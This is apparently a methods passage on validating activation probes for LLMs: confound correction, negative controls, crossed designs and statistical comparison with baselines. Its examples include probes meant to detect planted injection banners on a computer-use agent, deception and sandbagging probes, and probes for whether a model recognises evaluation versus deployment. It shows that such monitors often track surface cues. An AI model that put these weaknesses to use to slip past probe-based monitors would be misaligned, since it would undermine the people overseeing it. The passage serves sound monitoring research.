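The vectors a and b have one entry for each entry of h. For each entry of h, the researcher fits a straight line that predicts its value from prompt length, then subtracts the prediction from the actual value. Suppose an entry averages 1.0 in 300-token prompts and 1.4 in 340-token prompts. The line then has b = 0.01 and a = −2. If the entry is 1.5 in a 320-token prompt, the line predicts 1.2 and the corrected value is 0.3.

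The researcher should estimate a and b on the training runs and apply them unchanged to the held-out runs. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* predicted sex from brain scans while controlling for brain size and age, and found that fitting the correction on the training data alone gave scores closer to performance on new data than fitting it on the training and test data together. Fitting on both doesn't always inflate scores. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, it lowered the correlation between predicted and true values by 0.02 to 0.09, depending on the target.

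Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, applied the correction to 444 programming tasks. The label was behavioural: whether the first program that Qwen3-4B wrote for a task passed the tests. The probe used the last prompt token, before the model had written any code. Over 50 random splits, with the correction fitted on the training runs each time, the average AUROCs were:

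| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.881 |
| Activations after length removal | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Di Cicco also tried three nonlinear classifiers on prompt length, and none beat the logistic regression. Length therefore seems to explain only a small part of the probe's success. But the drop of 0.039 isn't a reliable measure of that part, because the correction can remove too little or too much.

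The linear correction removes too little if activations depend on length in a nonlinear way. If an activation entry is high for prompts of about 300 tokens and low for shorter and longer ones, its best-fitting line may be nearly flat, so the correction barely changes it. A probe can still use that entry if "cheapest" prompts cluster around 300 tokens and "fastest" prompts are either much shorter or much longer. A logistic regression on length alone would miss this pattern too. Adding terms such as length squared to both the correction and the regression helps, though no finite list of terms covers every possible curve.

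The correction removes too much when length and policy are correlated. In the example with 300 and 308 tokens, the fitted line passes through the average activations for the two policies, so after subtraction both averages are zero in the training data. Every linear probe then gives the two policies the same average score and cannot separate them. The best logistic regression has weights of zero and an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even if the model represents the policy perfectly. No correction can distinguish the effect of length from that of policy with such data, so the experimenter needs new prompts in which length varies independently of policy.

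In Di Cicco's tasks, longer problem statements may describe harder problems. If so, removing length also removes some information about difficulty, and some of the lost 0.039 could be real signal.

The correction can also add information about length, an effect described in *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023). Suppose an entry is always 0 or 1 and is unrelated to length, but a chance pattern in the training runs gives its fitted line a slight slope. After that line is subtracted, the entry's decimal places reveal each prompt's length, and a nonlinear classifier can exploit them. A linear probe is less exposed because every weighted sum of the corrected entries is uncorrelated with length in the training data.

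*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a likely case. Its predictions were slightly better with age, sex and education removed than with them left in, which the paper attributes to leakage. According to the paper, the risk is greatest when there are many features and the confound correlates strongly with the label. Probes have thousands of features, so a rise in a probe's score after length is removed should raise suspicion of leakage.

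### When the effect of length changes direction

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report a much larger drop in performance from removing length. They tried to detect failed runs of a customer-service agent. Their detector, which is not a trained probe, measures how far each step's activations lie from the average over known successful runs and uses the largest distance as the run's score. It reached an AUROC of 0.787, against 0.640 for transcript length and 0.716 for the number of steps.

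They then regressed the detector's score on the logarithm of transcript length, which lowered the AUROC to 0.679. Part of this drop may come from how the score is built, because a longer run has more steps and so more chances of a large distance, even if no single activation contains information about length.

The effect of length also depended on the domain. Failed runs tended to be longer in airline tasks, where transcript length scored 0.740, but slightly shorter in retail tasks, where it scored 0.456. A single regression line for all runs can't represent both patterns. If the purchasing agent works on several kinds of order, the metadata baseline should let the effect of length vary by kind, and the results should include a score for each.

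Comparing only examples of equal length avoids the regression. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) used such pairs, along with correlations that control for length, to study whether sentence embeddings contain information about the number of propositions in a sentence. Token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.810 with the human annotation, higher than two of the three probes. With length controlled, the probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. A rule-based proposition counter scored 0.416 on the equal-length pairs, which is worse than chance, so it had apparently been measuring little more than length. Using equal-length pairs requires no assumption about the shape of the relationship, but it discards data, and the 300-versus-308 example has no such pairs across the two policies.

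### Scenario identifiers

Like length, the scenario can predict a label, for example if the "fastest" instruction mostly appears with lists of perishable goods. Running every scenario equally often under both policies prevents this for a construction label, because the scenario identifier then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

Behavioural labels are harder, because the scenario influences what the agent does. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solves one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate uses no information about the individual run, yet it has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 runs. Within either task, every run gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

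The overall score is a weighted average:

overall AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks)

The weight w is the share of positive-negative pairs in which both runs come from the same task and, when there are several models, the same model. In the researchers' datasets, w was below 0.001, so the overall score contained almost no information about differences between runs of the same task. On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only the same model's failure rate on the task scored 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks.

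A grouped split stops a classifier from memorising individual scenarios, but the classifier can still learn what hard scenarios have in common. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used grouped splits throughout. On one dataset of 67,074 runs, classifiers that received the first two to twenty turns scored 0.66 to 0.67 overall and 0.49 to 0.50 within tasks.

A probe at the last prompt token must have a within-task AUROC of 0.5, because repeated runs of one prompt have identical activations at that point and so get identical scores. Di Cicco used such a probe, so its AUROC of 0.881 reflects how likely the model is to solve each problem, not whether a particular attempt will succeed. The wording of a problem may also reveal much about that likelihood. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that Ge and colleagues predicted agents' success on another coding benchmark from the problem statement alone,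 with an AUROC of 0.786. Di Cicco compares the probe with prompt length but not with a classifier that uses the problem text, which is a stronger baseline.

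## Negative controls

Researchers can remove the policy signal by randomising the labels, changing the model or rewriting the prompt. If the probe still scores high, something else must be producing the score.

### Random labels

A probe with enough weights can memorise which label goes with which word, even if the model represents nothing that connects the two. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to tag each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb wherever it appeared. Information about grammar in the model's activations doesn't help predict these random tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

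The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with a linear probe and with small neural networks that have one hidden layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, large hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
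| Neural network, small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real tags. But the large network also reached 92.8% accuracy on meaningless tags, so its high score on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to extract there.

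Pimentel and colleagues disagree with the preference for selective probes. They recommend using the probe with the highest score, because any probe's score is a lower bound on the information in the activations, and the highest score gives the tightest bound. That's correct if the goal is to estimate the total information, but their own proof makes that total uninteresting. If the question is how easily a simple classifier can extract the label, it makes sense to limit what the classifier can memorise.

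A more serious problem for assigned policies is that a highly selective probe may detect only one word. Suppose the purchasing agent's instructions come in 200 wordings, half with "cheapest" and half with "fastest", and each wording appears in many runs. A probe that detects "cheapest" gets an AUROC of 1 on the real labels. For the control task, the experimenter assigns each wording a random policy. About half of the "cheapest" wordings now have the label "fastest", so the word no longer predicts the label and the probe must memorise the wordings one by one. If it can't, its control score is about 0.5 and so is its selectivity, which is as high as one could expect. Selectivity therefore measures the probe's capacity to memorise, and a probe that relies on a surface cue can easily pass the test.

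### Shuffling within groups

A researcher who suspects that a probe relies on a particular cue can shuffle the labels while preserving their relationship to that cue. For example, if "cheapest" prompts tend to be shorter, the researcher shuffles labels only among prompts of the same length. Length then predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, but any link between prompt and label that doesn't depend on length is removed. Training a new probe on the shuffled labels shows how accurately a probe can predict labels from length alone.

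Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used token position as a negative control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had a model reason step by step, saved the activations at every token of the reasoning, and inserted them one at a time into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. Their label was whether the model then answered correctly, rather than a policy. Activations from early in the reasoning tend to lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting token position.

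As a control, the labels were shuffled among activations at the same position, and new probes were trained on them. Averaged over 25 tasks, the original probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 on Qwen2.5-7B, while the new probes reached only 0.55 and 0.53. Selectivity, the difference between the original and control AUROC, was 0.284 and 0.263 when computed from unrounded scores. In a variant closer to Hewitt and Liang's control, all activations at one position received the same random label. Probes reached about 0.62 and 0.60 on these labels, so the activations contain some information about position, but position explains little of the original result.

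However, the shuffle also mixes labels across questions. If insertion works at most tokens for some questions and almost never for others, a probe's selectivity could come from telling these questions apart. Comparing only activations from the same question would rule this out. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues similarly compared only runs of the same task.

The groups can also combine several cues. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) probed weights instead of activations. These weights were the vectors, one per vocabulary token, that Pythia-160M uses to turn its final activations into next-token scores. Each label was a word category, such as "animal". Animal words might differ from other words in frequency or length, so they shuffled labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length and other recorded properties. By training step 1,000, the probes beat at least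 95% of the shuffled scores for each of the 35 categories.

### How many shuffles

One shuffled score can be high or low by luck. A permutation test repeats the shuffle m times, retrains the probe each time, and counts the number b of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one. The p-value is:

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

The ones are added because the real labelling is one of the possible arrangements. If the labels were unrelated to the activations, the real score would be equally likely to take any rank among the 1 + m scores, so it would come first with probability 1/(1 + m).

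With 20 shuffles, the p-value therefore can't go below 1/21, or about 0.048. Even if the real AUROC is 1 and no shuffled score exceeds 0.6, the result only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value below 0.01 requires at least 100 shuffles. Mehrafarin and Konstas used 100,000 shuffles to test whether their probes transfer better between tasks that need the same type of reasoning. No shuffle matched the real difference, which by this formula gives a p-value of 1/100,001.

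The shuffle has to match how the experimenter assigned the labels. If each run of the purchasing agent yields ten activations, all ten share a policy, so the researcher should shuffle policies between whole runs. Shuffling the label of each activation separately makes the shuffled scores cluster too tightly around 0.5, so the p-value is too small.

A tiny p-value shows only that the probe found a real connection between activations and labels. Li and colleagues retrained their banner probe on shuffled labels, and it fitted the training steps perfectly but scored 0.492 on held-out steps. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the original probe's score of 0.998. This control doesn't show whether the original probe had detected a malicious instruction or just a banner.

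### Changing the model

A randomly initialised model has not been trained and understands nothing, but a probe can still score high on it. "Cheapest" and "fastest" have different random vectors, and random attention mixes a little of each into the vectors at later positions. A linear probe needs only a consistent difference. If it scores high on the untrained purchasing agent, the words alone are enough for that score. A low score is harder to interpret, because a probe may do better on the trained model simply because training made the model better at copying the word forward.

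Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained network on ELMo's word vectors, and a probe on its outputs tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on word identity. An untrained network is therefore a demanding baseline when words mostly determine the label. The accuracy gap was wider on a task that depends more on sentence structure, finding the word to which each word attaches grammatically: 79.9% for the untrained network, 89.7% for ELMo's first layer and 84.5% for its second.

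Controls can also show that a probe's accuracy depends on the model's activations. He et al. probed the activations of Pythia-6.9B for whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, and split the data so that no noun appeared in both the training and test sets. By training step 512, the probe was close to perfect. A classifier trained on the prompt's tokens stayed near chance because it had never seen the test nouns. A classifier trained on random numbers instead of activations also stayed near chance.

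A different control keeps the trained model and removes the policy. If the policy is in the prompt, the experimenter deletes the instruction from both versions of the prompt and trains a new probe on what remains. A score above 0.5 then means that the remaining text leaks the policy, perhaps because "fastest" was usually paired with perishable goods. If the policy was assigned by training, the model from before fine-tuning is useless as a control when the prompts are identical, because it produces the same activations for both policies. It's better to fine-tune two more copies on two random halves of the same mixed orders, so that neither half favours price or speed. If a probe can tell these copies apart as easily as the "cheapest" and "fastest" copies, the original probe's success may have had nothing to do with the policy.

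### Changing the prompt

Prompt controls test the probe on inputs that resemble the policy instruction in some ways but not others. The experimenter trains the probe to distinguish "Favour the cheapest supplier" from "Favour the fastest supplier", keeps the probe's weights fixed, and applies it to new prompts.

| Control | The "cheapest" version | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | "Some buyers favour the cheapest supplier. Choose any supplier." | The probe detects the words, even when they assign nothing |
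| Negation | "Do not favour the cheapest supplier." | The word "not" makes no difference |
| Quotation | "Another agent was told: 'Favour the cheapest supplier.' Choose any supplier." | The probe detects an instruction, whoever it is for |
| Paraphrase | "Keep spending as low as you can." | The probe doesn't depend on the original words |
| Code name | "Follow policy Q7." | The probe has learned an accidental difference |
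| Irrelevant instruction | "Use the metric system." | Any added instruction, or the added length, is enough |

In the first three rows, the other version has "fastest" instead of "cheapest". The other version could be "Get every order here without delay" for the paraphrase and "Follow policy R2" for the code name. The score is the AUROC for ranking the "cheapest" version above the other.

**Mention** is the most basic of these tests, and real probes can fail it, as false alarms on the word "sandbag" show. But mentioning a low price may also influence the agent. If the agent buys from the cheapest supplier more often after reading the first sentence, the prompt has partly assigned the policy and a high score may be correct, so it's worth checking the agent's orders as well as the probe's score.

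**Negation** can push a good probe's AUROC below 0.5. If the only realistic choice is between a cheap supplier and a fast one, "Do not favour the cheapest supplier" amounts to a "fastest" policy, so a probe that detects the policy should rank the two versions in reverse, with an AUROC near 0. If there are many other reasons to choose a supplier, the instruction barely narrows the choice, and the AUROC could reasonably be near 0.5. In both cases, an AUROC near 1 suggests that the probe responds to the word "cheapest" and not to the meaning of the sentence.

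**Quotation** repeats the full instruction, so it tests more than the mention does. A probe might learn to respond to the whole imperative sentence but fail to distinguish an order to this agent from an order to another, which would be a serious fault in a monitor for agents that read each other's messages. The model might also represent both agents' policies in a similar way, in which case the probe has found a policy but not whose it is.

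**Paraphrase** is the only control in the table for which a high score is the better result. A low score may mean that the probe learned the original words, or that the paraphrase assigns a slightly different policy. For example, an agent told to keep spending low might order less. A high score doesn't prove that the probe learned the policy, since "spending" and "cheapest" are related words and a sentence-embedding classifier might transfer just as well. The text-only baseline should therefore be tested on the same paraphrases.

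**Code names** are most useful with a newly trained probe. Q7 and R2 mean nothing to the agent, so they can't assign a policy, but a new probe will probably separate them perfectly because the tokens differ. If one probe scores 0.98 on the real instructions and another scores 0.98 on the code names, the first score is no evidence that the model represents a policy. A probe retrained on the mention or quotation prompts can also separate them by their tokens, so a report on any of these controls needs to state whether the probe was fixed or new.

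The experimenter can also define both code names in every prompt. In half of the runs, Q7 means the cheapest supplier and R2 the fastest, and in the other half the meanings are swapped. The last line is "Follow Q7" or "Follow R2". As in the earlier example with "Follow the other rule", a linear probe can succeed only if the model has combined the name with its definition.

**An irrelevant instruction** matters most as a control when the negative examples have no instruction at all. Every positive prompt then has an extra sentence, and the probe may detect only that. The irrelevant instruction should have as many tokens as the real one. If the probe ranks prompts with the irrelevant instruction far above those with no instruction, it is at least partly detecting that an instruction was added. The next step is to rank prompts with the real policy directly against those with the irrelevant instruction.

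### Scrambled, harmless and blank banners

Li and colleagues ran negative controls on their computer-use agent, whose banner probe had reached 0.998 for the label "this step contains a planted instruction". They replaced the malicious text with a harmless instruction of about the same length or with scrambled characters, or left the coloured box empty. They kept the screenshot, the position, the colour and, where there was text, the font the same. They then applied the original probe without retraining it.

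| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | not applicable |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Blank box | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe flags gibberish as reliably as an attack, and it flags a harmless instruction almost as reliably (middle column). A box without text raises its score much less. So the probe mostly responds to text on a banner, and a detector with these scores would flag almost any banner in the attack's style.

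The right-hand column measures whether the probe can make a finer distinction, between the attack and its imitation. The results don't show that it separates malicious from scrambled text. But it ranked the malicious banner above the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, so it may be somewhat sensitive to meaning. It may instead have learned the typography of the attacks, because the scrambled text kept their mix of characters, punctuation and capitals, while the harmless instructions didn't. Li and colleagues used only five harmless instructions, which they name as a main limitation.

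A poorly matched control would have given a different impression. The original plan included another harmless banner, with the same shape and position as the attack but a different colour, length and tone. The probe scored only 0.537 on it against clean steps. That result alone could have suggested that the probe doesn't respond to harmless banners, when it had probably learned what the malicious ones look like.

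The score of 0.489 invites a mistake in the opposite direction. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.327 to 0.647. That interval contains 0.5, but it also contains 0.62, which would be a modest ability to spot the malicious text. When two groups of n independent examples don't differ at all, the standard error of the AUROC is:

standard error = √((2n + 1) / (12n²))

With n = 20, the standard error is 0.092, so the interval extends about 0.18 to either side. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.62 would usually produce an interval that contains 0.5. Failing to find a difference in such a small sample is very weak evidence that there is none. Li and colleagues describe their result as a failure to rule out chance.

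To argue that two conditions are practically equal, a researcher should choose a tolerance in advance, such as 0.45 to 0.55, and check that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Even with an observed AUROC of exactly 0.5, that would take more than 250 banners of each kind. The same applies to every control in this section. For example, a mention control that scores 0.55 on 20 runs doesn't show that the probe ignores mere mentions of a policy.

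### Crossing context with format

A crossed design varies two features independently, so that every combination occurs. It is a natural way to determine whether a probe detects the property of interest or a surface cue that usually accompanies it. The method is central to a dispute over evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. In that dispute, the label is the prompt's context (evaluation or deployment) rather than a policy.

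Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, reported that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents the distinction between test and deployment contexts. They subtracted the average activations for deployment contexts from those for test contexts and used the resulting direction as a probe. On prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about their own situation, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.816. The controls scored lower, at 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features and not spurious correlations.

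These controls rule out some simple explanations. But a multiple-choice layout involves more than length or the number of special characters, so a probe could beat both baselines by detecting layout. Nguyen and colleagues looked at individual prompts and noticed that those classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that the probe could classify ordinary users' maths questions as tests. They also picked the best of 80 layers by its score on the same prompts, which makes 0.816 somewhat optimistic, though this probably can't explain the whole lead.

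Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the layout explanation on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with four sets of prompts:

- **Evaluation, benchmark format:** questions from three standard benchmarks
- **Evaluation, casual format:** opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues
- **Deployment, casual format:** opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats
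- **Deployment, benchmark format:** ShareGPT messages that another language model rewrote as benchmark questions

One probe was trained only on benchmark-format evaluations and casual deployment prompts, so each context always appeared in the same format. A second was trained on all four sets. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Probe trained on two sets | Probe trained on four sets |
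|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The size of each effect follows from simple averages. To get the effect of context, subtract the average of the two deployment rows from the average of the two evaluation rows:

effect of context = ½(98.8 + 0.0) − ½(0.0 + 94.5) = 2.15 points

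Doing the same for format gives:

effect of format = ½(98.8 + 94.5) − ½(0.0 + 0.0) = 96.65 points

So the first probe is almost purely a format detector. For the second probe, the effects are 95.65 points for context and 2.85 for format. Devbunova also had deployment messages rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout. The first probe classified practically none of them as evaluations, so it was responding to the layout and not to formal language. Devbunova doesn't rule out that models represent evaluation context, and takes the second probe's success as a sign that a probe can learn context once format no longer predicts it.

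### Are the four sets well matched?

The crossed design separates context from format, but the prompts differ in other ways. Both deployment sets come from ShareGPT, while the evaluation sets come from elsewhere. A probe could do well on all four sets by detecting which collection each prompt came from. The usual random split doesn't prevent this, because the training and test prompts come from the same collections. Devbunova matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the casual deployment messages. The MuTual lines are shorter than the rest, and the rewritten messages are slightly longer than the originals.

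Rewriting prompts with a model also introduces artifacts. At first, some of the rewritten prompts contained answers that the rewriting model had added. The first probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. Other artifacts of the rewriting could have helped the second probe, so its scores of 100% and 7.2% are much weaker evidence for a general representation of context than they appear to be.

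Two of the labels are also debatable. An opening line from a dialogue hardly looks like a test without the question that belongs to it, so it isn't clear that 0% is a failure. A user's message with four answer options attached is labelled "deployment" because of where the message came from, but a sensible reader who saw only the rewritten prompt would probably guess that it was a test. Format may be a legitimate reason to suspect an evaluation, so a probe that responds to it might be right if the aim is to find out whether a model treats a prompt as a test. But the first probe doesn't support the claim that the model has a concept of evaluation that is independent of layout.

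*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* avoids much of the format problem by building its probes from 16 matched pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe therefore can't directly learn to separate the two groups by format. The paper then tests the probes on ordinary user chats and prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, they reached an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. A probe that is trained on pairs differing by a few words and still works on real benchmarks is better evidence than a probe trained on the benchmarks themselves.

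But only the training pairs are matched. As the paper acknowledges, its test prompts differ in topic, style and length. The direction may respond partly to words associated with examinations, or to formality, and either could separate MASK from casual chats. One result also fits badly with a single representation of context. In Nemotron3-49B, when the probe's scores were averaged over all tokens, ordinary chats fell between MASK and the two benchmarks used to set the decision threshold, one of maths problems and one of questions about common misconceptions. If the direction represented evaluation, all three should have been on the same side of the chats.

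The paper's control with random directions doesn't resolve this. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, and a random direction is as likely as its reverse, so the average over many random directions must be close to 0.5 however different the two groups are. Only the spread is informative, and it was narrow, which suggests that an arbitrary direction wouldn't separate the prompts as well as the probe did. But we still can't tell which of the many differences between MASK and ordinary chats the probe used.

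The matched-pair probe and the crossed test would complement each other. To build a better set of crossed prompts, a researcher would put each question from a single collection into both formats and add a sentence stating the context, using several wordings of equal length. The researcher would keep all versions of a question on the same side of the train-test split and hold some wordings back for testing.

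For the purchasing agent, the experimenter could write each policy both as a sentence and as a form field, such as "Selection rule: lowest price". The experimenter would train the probe to distinguish "cheapest" written as a sentence from "fastest" written as a form field, then test it on "cheapest" as a form field and "fastest" as a sentence. An AUROC near 1 would mean that the probe detects the policy across formats, and an AUROC near 0 would mean that it detects the format instead.

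## How to compare a probe with its baselines

A comparison can unfairly favor the probe if a researcher tries 28 layers for the probe but only one setting for the text classifier, or picks the best layer by looking at the test runs. The researcher should split the data first, choose all settings on the training side, and only then score the probe and the baselines on the same test runs.

### Splitting by scenario

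In an example with 100 scenarios, each with its own list of suppliers, the purchasing agent runs once under each of the two policies. A grouped split puts both runs of a scenario in the training set or both in the test set.

Without grouping by scenario, a classifier can recognise scenarios it saw in training. This would raise its score if all runs of a scenario had the same policy, but with pairs it lowers the score. For example, if the "cheapest" run of scenario 12 is in the training set and the "fastest" run is in the test set, a classifier that associates scenario 12 with "cheapest" gets the test run wrong.

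To test whether the probe works on new wordings, the researcher has to hold out wordings as well as scenarios. When every wording occurs with every scenario, the test set should contain only runs in which both are new. The researcher has to leave runs in which only one is new out of both the training set and the test set.

### Choosing the layer and tuning the baseline

Choosing a layer is part of training, so it should use only training data. In nested selection, the researcher sets aside 20 scenarios for testing and divides the other 80 into smaller folds. For each combination of layer and regularisation strength (the size of the penalty on large weights), the researcher trains a probe on most of the 80 scenarios and scores it on the rest. The researcher then uses the best combination to train a new probe on all 80 and scores it once on the 20 test scenarios. This is repeated with a different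 20 each time until all 100 scenarios have been used for testing. The best layer may differ between repeats, so the average test score measures the whole procedure rather than any one layer.

Picking the layer on the test runs always favours the probe. With 20 test pairs and no signal, the share of pairs that a probe ranks correctly has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(0.25/20) = 0.11, so the best of 28 independent layers would score about 0.72 on average. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

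Jung and colleagues, who predicted the type of the next event in a story, used a simpler version with one fixed split. For each model, they trained on 300 stories, chose the settings on 100 and tested on the last 100. They fitted the probes and the text classifiers with the same procedure, choosing from the same five penalty strengths. They also chose one layer per model before comparing it with the text baselines.

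The tuning is close to equal, except that layer was also selected for the probes, which gives them more chances of a good input. This doesn't bias the test scores, because the test stories weren't used in the selection. The text baseline could have similar freedom if its input were selected from word counts, character sequences and several embedding models within the same folds.

### Seventeen pairs against fourteen

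Suppose the probe and the text baseline have both scored 20 held-out scenario pairs. A classifier ranks a pair correctly if it gives the "cheapest" run the higher score. The probe ranks 17 pairs correctly and the text baseline 14.

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 12 | 5 |
| Probe wrong | 2 | 1 |

The 13 pairs on which they agree don't help to decide which classifier is better. Of the seven others, five favour the probe. If the two classifiers were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, so the exact version of McNemar's test asks how often seven tosses split 5–2 or more unevenly, in either direction:

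p = 2 × (1 + 7 + 21) / 2⁷ = 58/128 = 0.45

The numbers 1, 7 and 21 count the ways to get zero, one and two heads in seven tosses. A split this uneven turns up almost half the time by luck, so the lead of 17 to 14 is not evidence of an advantage. (The permutation test in the previous section answers a different question, whether the probe beats chance.)

The exact test is conservative. With fewer than six disagreements, it can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if all of them favour the probe. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the less conservative mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Here that probability is 21/128, so the p-value falls to 37/128, or 0.29, which doesn't change the conclusion.

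With 200 pairs in the same proportions, the disagreements split 50–20 and the exact p-value falls below 0.001. Fagerland and colleagues report that an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 requires about 104 pairs with the mid-p test and 113 with the exact test. These are averages over 15 settings, and the researchers warn against using them to plan a study because the number of pairs needed varies a lot from case to case.

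A p-value doesn't convey the size of the lead, so an interval is more useful. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing it from the difference on each item. Let d be +1 for a pair that only the probe ranks correctly, −1 for a pair that only the baseline ranks correctly, and 0 otherwise. With n pairs and an average difference of D:

standard error = √( Σ(d − D)² / (n(n − 1)) )

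For the 20 pairs, D is 0.15 and the standard error is 0.13, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.41. For the 200 pairs, it runs from 0.07 to 0.23.

Working with differences usually narrows the interval, because classifiers tend to get the same items wrong. It barely helps here, because both classifiers are right on 12 pairs, close to the 17 × 14 / 20 = 11.9 expected if their errors were independent.

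### Resampling whole scenarios

AUROC compares runs across scenarios, so it has no simple difference for each pair. The usual solution is a paired bootstrap. The researcher draws 20 scenarios at random from the 20 test scenarios, with repeats allowed, takes all the runs of each, then computes both AUROCs on this sample and subtracts one from the other. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Both classifiers must be scored on the same draws, or the interval won't account for some scenarios being harder for both.

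Resampling single runs or steps treats related examples as independent, which usually makes the interval too narrow. On a reading benchmark that asks many questions about each passage, Miller reports a standard error of 0.44 when the questions are treated as independent and 1.34 when the shared passages are taken into account. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. Li and colleagues likewise resampled their 20 test tasks rather than individual steps.

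Such an interval treats the trained classifiers as fixed, so it leaves out variation from the choice of training split. One experimenter reported in a forum post that a deception probe scored from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed of the split, probably because the validation set had only about 17 honest dialogues. It's therefore worth repeating the whole procedure with several splits and reporting the spread.

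A researcher who makes many comparisons also needs a stricter significance threshold for each. Jung and colleagues corrected for 120 tests and counted the probe as better only if it significantly beat both of their main text baselines.

### Reading a win, a tie or a loss

**A win** shows that the probe beats the baselines the researcher tried, so it is only as convincing as the strongest of them. The lower end of the interval also matters, because a lead that could be as small as 0.001 hardly justifies reading a model's activations.

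When a probe ties with a baseline, the test can't show whether the probe detects the policy or a surface cue. If every prompt for the "cheapest" policy contains the word "cheapest", a word search, a probe that detects the word and a probe that detects the policy will all score 1. To tell the two probes apart, the researcher needs examples on which they would give different answers, such as the misleading queries and the prompt controls in the earlier sections.

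Many ties occur simply because the experiment is too small to detect a difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that the chance of detecting a real difference between two classifiers depends on the size of the test set, the size of the difference and how often the classifiers agree. The worked example is a tie of this kind, because its interval includes both zero and a lead of 0.4. As with the negative controls, a claim that two scores are practically equal needs a tolerance chosen in advance, such as the 0.05 AUROC that *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) set for one of its comparisons. Even if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, the two classifiers could still be using different information.

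When a probe loses to a baseline, the activations may lack the information in an accessible form, or the probe may have had a poor layer, the wrong token position or too little training data. Li and colleagues' probes lost to metadata on the two text surfaces, and chance couldn't explain the gap, because the probes' intervals ended at 0.818 and 0.902, well below the metadata classifier's perfect score. But the comparison favored metadata, because a length difference gave away the label and each probe had to fit 107,520 weights from only 48 attacked steps.

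A learning curve helps check whether the sample is too small. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which probes for environmental, social and governance topics in sentences, refitted its probe on 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 training sentences. If a probe is still improving at the largest size, it might overtake the baseline with more data.

### Adding activations to the baseline

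A probe can score lower than a baseline and still detect information that the baseline misses. Suppose that 90 of 100 prompts name the policy in familiar words, and the other ten use expressions too rare for a word-count classifier to learn. The text classifier gets the 90 right and guesses about half of the other ten correctly, for a total of about 95. A probe that works only on the ten rare cases gets those right and guesses about half of the 90 correctly, for a total of about 55. A classifier that uses both the text and the activations could get all 100 right.

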